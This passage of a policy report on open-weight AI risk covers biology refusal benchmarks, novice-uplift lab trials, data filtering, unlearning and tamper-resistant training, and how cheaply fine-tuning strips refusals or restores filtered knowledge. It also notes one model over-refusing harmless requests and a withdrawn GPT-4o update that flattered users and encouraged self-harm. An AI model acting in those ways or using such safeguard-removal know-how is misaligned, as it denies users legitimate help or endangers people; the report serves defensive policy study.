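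A developer that publishes weights only when it can rule out serious danger would have had to test GLM-5.2 without refusals before publishing it, while one that withholds weights only on proof of danger could have published it without that test. The lag inference supports the stricter developer's caution, but it doesn't show how many attacks withholding the model would prevent.

### Which biology questions the models refuse

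GLM-5.2's refusals were weak even before anyone removed them. It refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, and CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. As in hacking, publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because CAISI only varied the wording of its prompts and did not change the weights.

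SecureBio's BioTIER test contains 398 biology requests that a model should refuse from the general public and 144 harmless or borderline ones that it should answer. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the requests. Marshall and colleagues put each request to 52 models ten times, then repeated the test on four closed models on July 2, 2026.

| Model | Weights | Hazardous requests refused | Refused on July 2 |
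|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | Not repeated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% | Not repeated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | About 46% | 73.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 37.1% | Not repeated |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% | Not repeated |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% | Not repeated |

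GLM-5.2 refused a third of BioTIER's requests and none of SaferAI's, probably because BioTIER's are more plainly dangerous. Some of the answers to BioTIER may not be failures of refusal training. SecureBio thinks verified scientists should be able to discuss the research in 149 of the 398 requests, so a company might deliberately let its model answer some of them. Refusing more can also make a model less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless and borderline requests, while most of the other models answered over 98%.

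A person who wants answers to such questions hardly needs to remove refusals, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388. But Marshall and colleagues checked only whether the answers contained what the user had asked for, not whether they were correct, and an older model that answers everything may be wrong more often. In biology, removing refusals matters mainly because it lets users get better answers from a stronger model such as GLM-5.2.

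The July results show how much closed models depend on protections outside their weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose by 28 points in a few weeks, and almost all of its refusals now came from a filter on Google's servers. In October and November, SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) recorded that Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3% of harmless and borderline requests to answering 56.7% in a week, while still refusing about 99% of hazardous ones. Anthropic could make that improvement after release because it controls the filter.

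Even a leading developer's refusal training can have large gaps. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests done before OpenAI released the model in November. A version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. The versions with full safeguards had refused them all along, so the filters would have covered the gap if nobody had found it. An open-weight model with the same gap would have had no outer filters to cover it.

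Comparable biology results for the strongest open-weight models are harder to find. The September assessments of GLM-5.3 by Fasano and colleagues and by CAISI are about hacking.

### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

A model that answers dangerous questions adds to the risk only if people can do something with the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether they can. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. The participants attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

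The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added near the end. The safety filters were off. Participants had no instructor and had to work out the methods and choose the right materials themselves.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. At keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

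These results make a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate one. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance would require roughly 600 people, about four times as many as the trial had.

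Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when the work was done entirely on a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and let some use AI while others had only the internet. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not get the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with potentially harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards.

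Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so better models do not explain the difference between their results. The two ratios are not directly comparable because they measure different things, but the obvious explanation is that knowing an answer does not give a beginner the skill to use it. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because techniques are easier to learn by watching.

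These results do not show that manual skill is a lasting barrier. Growing cells depends heavily on manual skill, yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it, which surprised the researchers. Far fewer assembled the specified pieces of DNA. That task also requires analysing genetic sequences, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those are the kinds of mistakes that better models are most likely to stop making.

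Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack would be. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a single project. If only about one beginner in twenty finished even under these conditions, few groups that want a reliable weapon would choose this kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and was consulted on its design, but had no authority over it.

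Neither study measured how much AI helps a trained biologist, who can recognise a wrong answer and already has the manual skill. Help for experts matters more for the worst case, since US investigators concluded that a government anthrax researcher sent the contaminated letters of 2001. It could increase the harm each expert could do, whereas AI that helped only novices would increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. A developer could find no effect in a trial with novices and still publish a model that is dangerous when experts use it.

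Trials are also slow compared with the release of new models. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and GLM-5.2 came out four months later. By the time the results could inform a decision about open weights, open-weight models had probably caught up with the models tested, and closed models had improved further. It is reasonable to think that GLM-5.2 offers at least as much help as the tested models did. In the earlier example with ten groups, a factor of 1.4 meant 400 expected deaths, but that calculation assumes that an effect on beginners' laboratory tasks carries over to a complete attack by a determined group.

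### Predictions made before the first attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It presents two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

After an attack, people could adjust almost any theory of AI risk to fit what happened, and commentators would be tempted to blame whichever safeguard they already distrusted. Predictions made in advance make this harder. For example, a prediction that the attacker would need an altered copy of an open-weight model would be wrong if investigators found that the original model had answered every question.

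Such predictions concern how an attack would happen more than how likely it is, and a single attack could test them only roughly. They are most useful before an attack, as a list of mistakes that developers, distributors and governments can still correct. Scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses, and Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, likewise argues for building several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates that AI-enabled biological weapons work. For open-weight models, those layers have to be in place before release or lie outside the model, as with the checks that suppliers make before selling DNA.

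## Can dangerous capability be kept out of a model or removed from it?

Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model, and this protection withstands tampering much better than refusal training does. The best evidence comes from biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in specialised texts that a developer can leave out of the training data. But someone who has suitable texts can cheaply train the knowledge back in, and a model that lacks it can still use what it finds in a search. Attempts to remove knowledge from a finished model have mostly failed. Hacking skill is harder to keep out or remove than biology knowledge, because it grows out of the programming ability that makes a model useful.

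Researchers have tried three alternatives to refusal training:

- Pretraining filtering leaves dangerous material out of the data from which a model first learns, so that the ability never develops.
- Unlearning takes a model that has already learned the material and trains it to lose the knowledge.
- Tamper-resistant training shapes the weights so that an attacker who trains the model further makes slow progress.

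Any of these methods, if it worked, would reduce the harm that determined misusers can do with a downloaded model, so the crossover would come at a higher level of capability.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested pretraining filtering by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one model on ordinary data and the others on the same data with material related to biological threats removed. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. Training from scratch is expensive, but it ensured that the models differed only in their training data.

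Nobody can check hundreds of millions of documents by hand, so the researchers built a filter with two stages:

1. An AI model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats. A program then searched every training document for these terms and let through any that contained fewer than two. This is a simple text search, so it costs very little, and it cleared more than 91% of the documents.
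2. A small language model read the documents that the search had flagged and estimated how likely each was to contain unwanted material. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 labelled examples. It could keep a leaflet telling people to cover their coughs, even though the leaflet mentioned pathogens, and reject a text on how to create one.

The second stage used about 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, which would cost about $6,000 to $12,000 at $2 to $4 per GPU-hour.

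The researchers used the second stage sparingly. For the first 500 billion tokens, both versions of the filter discarded every document the word search flagged, 8.42% of the total. In the final phase of training, which used more specialised text, the strong version did the same and discarded 9.36%. The weak version let the small model decide in that phase and discarded 4.96%. Most of the protection therefore came from the word search, a crude filter that also discarded a lot of harmless science.

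The researchers measured the effect with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which they first had to repair because a model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers. They kept 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and made a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the second test. The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

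These models were weak by 2025 standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version reached 50% on the standard biology test and did not train any of the models to hold a conversation. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that standard tests could also miss some of the damage from discarding so much text.

### What it takes to put the knowledge back

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the kind of text that the filter had removed. This training ran for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and used 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best post-training safeguards. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps.

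Filtering also survived further training on harmless text. When the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the filtered ones learned nothing about biological threats. Circuit breaking, the main post-training safeguard in the comparison, scrambles a model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. It quickly stopped working during this training, even though the articles had nothing to do with biology. A business that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to weaken the safeguard by accident, whereas it might weaken refusals this way.

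An attack of ten thousand training steps costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single GPU and costs around $50. O'Brien and colleagues similarly point out that anybody able to run 100 steps of training can run several thousand for very little more.

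O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part of undoing a filter may be finding the right text, because an attacker has to supply knowledge the model lacks, which isn't necessary when removing refusals. The documents and questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy cost over $200,000 to produce, although they are fairly harmless. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good set of training texts could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, though they add that nobody understands well how much it would need to contain.

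If they are right, filtering protects best against novices, who cannot tell which papers matter and would gain more from the model than experts who can. But a novice could download a model that someone else had retrained, just as they could download one with its refusals removed.

### Knowledge that a model can look up

A model can use a fact it didn't learn in training if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. A model connected to a search engine could find many such texts.

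O'Brien and colleagues argue that this adds little danger, because a person with the same search engine could find the text directly. That is fair for a single fact but less convincing for an AI agent that can read several hundred papers overnight and combine them. On the other hand, a model that knows nothing about a subject may search for the wrong things. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models. Until someone does, a filtered model's score when working from memory will be weak evidence of what it could do with a browser.

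Adding circuit breaking as a safeguard stopped filtered models from answering even when the answer was in the text they had been given. However, none of the defences held against an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. They had an AI model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and added the rewritten documents to the final phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone. Further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned to guess better from text that merely resembled biology.

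### Would filtering work in a much larger model?

The strongest open-weight models have about a hundred times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and their size could make filtering more or less effective. A larger model learns more from each document, so it might learn more from the few dangerous texts that a filter misses. For example, GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in the English web pages OpenAI trained it on.

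Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data became more effective as models grew. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They hid only the medical words and phrases in each document and kept the rest. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they discarded whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps widened with model size.

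The filtered models could also still learn to refuse questions about the subject they knew nothing about. After the same refusal training, models trained without medical words refused medical questions twice as often as ordinary models did, and refused other questions no more than before. Rathi and Radford think that the model only has to detect that the words are unfamiliar. Models trained on data with whole documents removed did much worse, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

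In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the discarded documents as well. After every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining, they took one step in the opposite direction on these documents, to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. The table gives their results for models with about a billion weights.

| Method | Medical text needed to catch up (tokens) | Compared with filtering alone | Added error on biology questions |
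|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 | 0.44 |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 times | 1.13 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million | 2.2 times | 1.01 |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20 times | 0.59 |

The last column shows the damage to a neighbouring subject the researchers wanted to keep. Suppression did less of this damage than the two methods in the middle rows. Its advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. But two million tokens is still only about 20 novels' worth of text. The figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, which is easier than answering expert questions.

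Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, and hardly affected performance on other proteins. But training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, costing between $47 and $79 in the most expensive case. Lack of data is also less of an obstacle here, because researchers share protein sequences in public databases.

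These studies disagree on how the retraining needed to undo a filter changes as models get larger. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford originally trained their larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the amount of text needed to undo ordinary filtering changed little with model size, from 0.13 million tokens for the smallest model to 0.10 million for one nine times its size.

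The cost of retraining a larger model depends heavily on whether the attacker needs more text. GLM-5.2 has about 109 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. If the amount of text stayed the same and the computing for each token grew in proportion to size, the $50 attack would cost about $5,500, close to what Anthropic spent on removing the refusals from GLM-5.3. If the amount of text also grew in proportion, the attack would cost around $600,000. Many large models would cost less to retrain than these rough estimates suggest because they use only some of their weights for each token. For example, gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion.

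Only tests on larger models can settle the question, but the language models that researchers trained from scratch on filtered data in 2026 were smaller than those of 2025. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* still appear to be the largest in any public test of this kind.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning would be more convenient than filtering if it worked. A developer could train a model normally, find out what it can do, and then remove only the dangerous part. Most methods train the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

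L(θ) = S(θ) + λK(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. S is large when the model does well on a set of dangerous texts, and K is large when its behaviour on ordinary texts has changed. The number λ sets how much the developer prioritises preserving normal ability. The methods differ mainly in S. The simplest trains the model to predict the dangerous texts badly. Another, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of those texts towards a random pattern.

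Both terms describe the model at release, not how it will respond to further training. Casper and colleagues report that when outside researchers attacked the best methods, including some designed to resist tampering, they needed at most several hundred training steps to undo them. Methods that resisted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of several well-known unlearning methods, tested on biology, prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough different attack settings. A developer that tests its safeguard against only one weak attack can easily conclude, mistakenly, that it works.

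*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, offers one explanation. Some methods leave the weights in a position where the dangerous knowledge is suppressed but a small change in almost any direction brings it back. Tamper-resistant training tries to find a safer position by replacing S(θ) with its worst nearby value:

L(θ) = max S(θ + δ) + λK(θ), where δ is any change to the weights no larger than ρ

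During training, the program repeatedly looks for the small change δ that would restore the most dangerous knowledge, which is roughly what an attacker would do. It then adjusts the weights so that even this change restores little. The method's weakness is that the developer must choose the limit ρ in advance, while the attacker can keep training for as long as the money lasts. Casper and colleagues add that existing methods train against only a narrow range of attacks, and that a safeguard that withstands one kind may fail against another.

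### Stopping a model from learning later

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) considers the case where a developer wants to stop a model from learning a subject it doesn't yet know, for instance because a filter kept the subject out of its training data.

Two models can score equally low on a subject and still improve at very different speeds when trained on it. When a model trains on new text, the program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would most quickly reduce the model's errors. Li and colleagues prove that one small training step can raise a model's score on a forbidden subject by at most about ηCg, where η is the size of the step, C is how sensitive the score is to changes in the weights, and g is the size of the part of the gradient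 that affects the forbidden subject. Ordinary unlearning lowers the score but can leave g as large as before, so an attacker can retrain the model on the subject just as fast, though from a lower starting score.

Their method, gradient sealing, is meant to make g small. They first train a disposable copy of the model on some forbidden material and note which of its internal switches become more active. In the original model, they then push those switches so far towards "off" that small changes no longer affect them much. Further training on the forbidden subject should then have little effect.

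The table shows how attacked models scored with this defence, with the best of eight earlier methods, and with no defence. Lower scores are better. The biology and hacking tests are multiple-choice, so guessing would score about 25%. The other test uses facts about invented authors, so the model could not have known them beforehand.

| Test | No defence | Best earlier method | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
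| Biology questions | 65.36% | 34.83% | 34.13% |
| Hacking questions | 43.83% | 31.08% | 30.23% |
| Invented authors, attacker uses the defender's own material | 90.92% | 48.08% | 45.08% |
| Invented authors, attacker uses different material | 90.92% | 92.90% | 92.85% |

The results in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because the attacks lasted only 150 steps, compared with 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, and gradient sealing beat the best older method by less than one percentage point. The last two rows come from a model with 9 billion weights, the largest in the study. The defence roughly halved the score when the attacker used the same material as the defender, but did nothing when the attacker used different material, as a real attacker almost certainly would. Even with the same material, the model reached 96% after a longer attack, while keeping at least 90% of its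 general ability.

The method did better on smaller models. With a 1-billion-weight Llama model and different material, it cut the attacker's highest score from 50% to 28%. It may therefore be a useful addition to filtering on small models, but these results don't support relying on it for a large one.

### Why hacking is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but works badly for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering is more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has failed for some niche scientific topics.

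Only part of dangerous biological capability depends on specialised papers that can be filtered out of the training data. Many of the facts about particular viruses are in such papers, and a model that never reads them will not know those facts. But the ability to work out why an experiment failed comes from much wider training in science. A filter broad enough to remove that ability would also remove much of what makes a model useful to biologists.

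Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works much less well for hacking. To find a security flaw, a person has to read a program closely, predict what it will do with unexpected input and test the prediction. Programmers do the same when they fix ordinary bugs. A developer could leave out guides to attack tools and accounts of past break-ins, but the model would still learn these skills from millions of ordinary programs. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model from Meta, acknowledges that models with strong coding abilities may also be able to automate cybersecurity tasks, for attack or defence.

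*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) provides some evidence for this overlap. It tests marking dangerous sentences in the training data instead of deleting them. General text was enough to preserve the model's normal behaviour for biology, but for hacking the researchers had to add 4,173 documents on computer security. Harmless security knowledge lies closer to the dangerous material, so without these documents the model would have refused too many legitimate questions.

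Z.ai says that every improvement in GLM-5.3 over GLM-5.2 came from post-training on the same base model, which is the model produced by pretraining. The large rise in its ability to build exploits therefore required no new pretraining data. Filtering the pretraining data could have prevented the rise only by making the base model worse at programming, which post-training builds on.

Developers can still leave cybersecurity tasks out of post-training. But if the early figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro are right, Moonshot AI did not limit that model enough by removing hacking-related material. General improvements in programming and carrying out long tasks may therefore raise hacking ability even without targeted training.

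Other people can also supply the practice later. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes how an independent team of seven used post-training to improve the coding and hacking skills of existing open-weight models. This took far more work than removing refusals because the team had to collect and check many exercises. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that good examples of real attacks are hard to obtain and that labelling malicious software takes experts a lot of time. Leaving out such training is therefore a real obstacle to attackers, but only until a capable group overcomes it and publishes the result.

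The same paper argues that defenders need AI systems with offensive skills because they have to find flaws before attackers do. On this view, a developer that managed to remove hacking ability from open-weight models would mostly harm the defenders who rely on them, while well-funded attackers would train their own models. The argument is stronger for organisations that cannot get access to the best closed models.

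### Who filters, and what it costs

A developer has to choose a filter before it knows what the model will be able to do. If the filter is too weak, the developer may not find out until training has finished, and might then have to start again. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, which would cost more than $4 million at $2 an hour. Filtering is cheap by comparison, so a cautious developer has reason to filter too much, but legitimate users then lose more. For example, a model that cannot predict how a virus will mutate is less useful to someone who designs vaccines.

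Filtering errors are hard to avoid because training data comes in many languages and whether a text is dangerous often depends on its context. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters. Rathi and Radford, however, found that even an inaccurate filter could work well if the developer set it to remove more text and had enough computing power to make up for the loss.

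Several developers already filter their training data in some form. OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o when it trained gpt-oss. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that it had worked. So a developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence about what the model knows.

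The case of gpt-oss supports this caution. Casper and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues' work as an example of ineffective filtering. Despite the filtering, the model passed one of the expert baselines in biology after OpenAI fine-tuned it. An unfiltered version might have done even better, but outsiders don't have one to compare it with.

Filtering is more established in specialised biology models, whose developers usually publish the weights. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins, which made it substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in them. But Maiwald and colleagues cite research in which further training on the missing genomes improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities.

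A newer approach might hinder legitimate researchers less. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to store what a model learns about each sensitive subject in a separate part of its weights, which the developer can later delete. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a part gave nearly the same result as filtering its subject out of the training data. The developer could test the complete model before deciding what to delete, but would have to choose in advance which subjects to store separately.

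Related work suggests the idea may extend to later stages of training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a similar method to 8-billion-weight models trained with rewards and 32-billion-weight models trained on examples. It removes unwanted behaviours, which may be easier to isolate than a skill like hacking, because hacking shares so much with ordinary programming.

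With a modular model, a developer could publish the weights without the sensitive parts and keep a complete version on its own computers for vetted researchers. The published weights would have much the same weakness as a filtered model, since anyone with suitable texts could try to train them on the missing subject.

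## What does delaying or withholding the weights achieve?

A developer that withholds a model's weights keeps its screening, monitoring and account checks, which would not apply to downloaded copies. It can also withdraw the model, or publish the weights later. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

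Delaying or withholding the weights offers protection until someone else publishes an equally capable model, because people who want the ability without the safeguards can then use that model instead. The value of a delay therefore depends on what defenders do with the time. In 2026, Anthropic gave some defenders nearly five months with a powerful hacking model before a comparable open-weight one appeared, and Z.ai gave its partners about two weeks.

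### Anthropic's head start

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available, because it was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead offered it to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

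Around August 28, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which did about as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests. That gave the first Project Glasswing partners a head start of about 143 days. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on June 2, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and they had at most 87 days. Anthropic predicted in the same announcement that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but the first one with open weights came out in less than three.

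The figure of 143 days is approximate because some partners had used the model for several weeks before the launch. Barry found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models, which would place it slightly below Mythos Preview. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between early October and early November, after 183 to 214 days. Vetted defenders also had a better model, Claude Mythos 5, by August. Baptista and Chen describe a Z.ai test in which Claude Mythos 5 completed 247 attack-development tasks in six hours and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

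### How many flaws did defenders patch?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22, says that the first 50 or so partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but does not say how many they had fixed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Few other partners have published comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the 10,000 the partners patched during the head start.

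More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to the volunteers and companies that maintain each project. Coopersmith (2026) recorded an early count in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined the figures near the end of the 143 days in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

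| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 (day 45) | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Around the end of August | 26,153 | About 2,500 | 421 |
| November 2 (day 209) | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

By the end of the head start, maintainers had patched about a sixth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and less than 2% of all the possible flaws its models had found. Both shares may be too high, because Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 fixes at the time, and Garrity could not reconcile it with the headline figure of 421.

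The share of possible flaws makes the result look worse than it was, because some of them are false alarms and many are minor. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of those they had reviewed by November, but maintainers often rated the flaws as less serious than Claude did. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still within the 90 days that its policy normally allows before it publishes a flaw, some had probably released fixes that it hadn't noticed, and many were overloaded. A few had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The first reason was much weaker by November, more than five months after May 22. Even if all 629 patches known by then fixed flaws reported by May 22, they would cover only 39% of those flaws.

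Between those two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would have patched roughly 100 more with another month of head start.

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, but it could still publish how many flaws its partners have fixed. The partners may have done much better than open-source maintainers, since companies can assign paid staff to repair their own code. Anthropic reports that business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7 was already on general sale, so this isn't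 evidence that restricting Mythos Preview helped.

A patch also protects people only once they install it, and programmers keep introducing new flaws. Mozilla used the head start more visibly than almost anyone, but GLM-5.3 still broke into six later versions of Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment.

### How patching changes the value of a delay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers with an unrestricted model could at first do 100 units of harm a month, and that defenders patch enough flaws to reduce this by 10 every month. If the developer published the weights immediately, attackers would do 100 units of harm in the first month, 90 in the second and so on, for a total of 550 over ten months. If only defenders had the model for the first five months, attackers would start at 50 units a month and do 150 in total.

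If each month of defenders' work reduced the monthly harm by only 2, the same five-month head start would lower the ten-month total from 910 to 810. The delay prevents 73% of the harm in the first case and 11% in the second. If defenders patched nothing, the delay would only postpone the harm by five months.

The open-source figures are closer to the slow case. For those projects, paying people to check reports and write patches would probably have achieved more than a longer head start. Anthropic came to a similar view and said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

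### Z.ai's two weeks

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said it would publish the weights in about two weeks. According to the Wired report *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Z.ai explained that the model's abilities could help attackers as well as defenders, so selected security partners would first evaluate it "in controlled settings". Z.ai also wanted time for more security checks and stronger safeguards. KrASIA reports that it initially limited the most sensitive hacking functions to partners and verified users. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights.

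The partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that their work with Z.ai uncovered 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai published that total on the day it announced the model, so the partners had found those flaws before the two-week delay began, and the delay mainly gave software makers time to fix them.

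Two weeks is very little time for that. According to Anthropic, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. A software maker that learned of a flaw on August 14 and worked at that speed would have had a patch ready just as the weights came out, and its users would still have had to install it. At the rate open-source maintainers patched the flaws Anthropic reported, they would produce about 45 patches in two weeks.

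Strengthening the safeguards achieved even less outside Z.ai's own service, because other people soon removed the refusal training, the only safeguard in the weights. Z.ai's limits on sensitive functions also had little effect once anyone could download the model. Axios reported that Z.ai had acknowledged when it announced the model that it couldn't control how people modified or used it after release.

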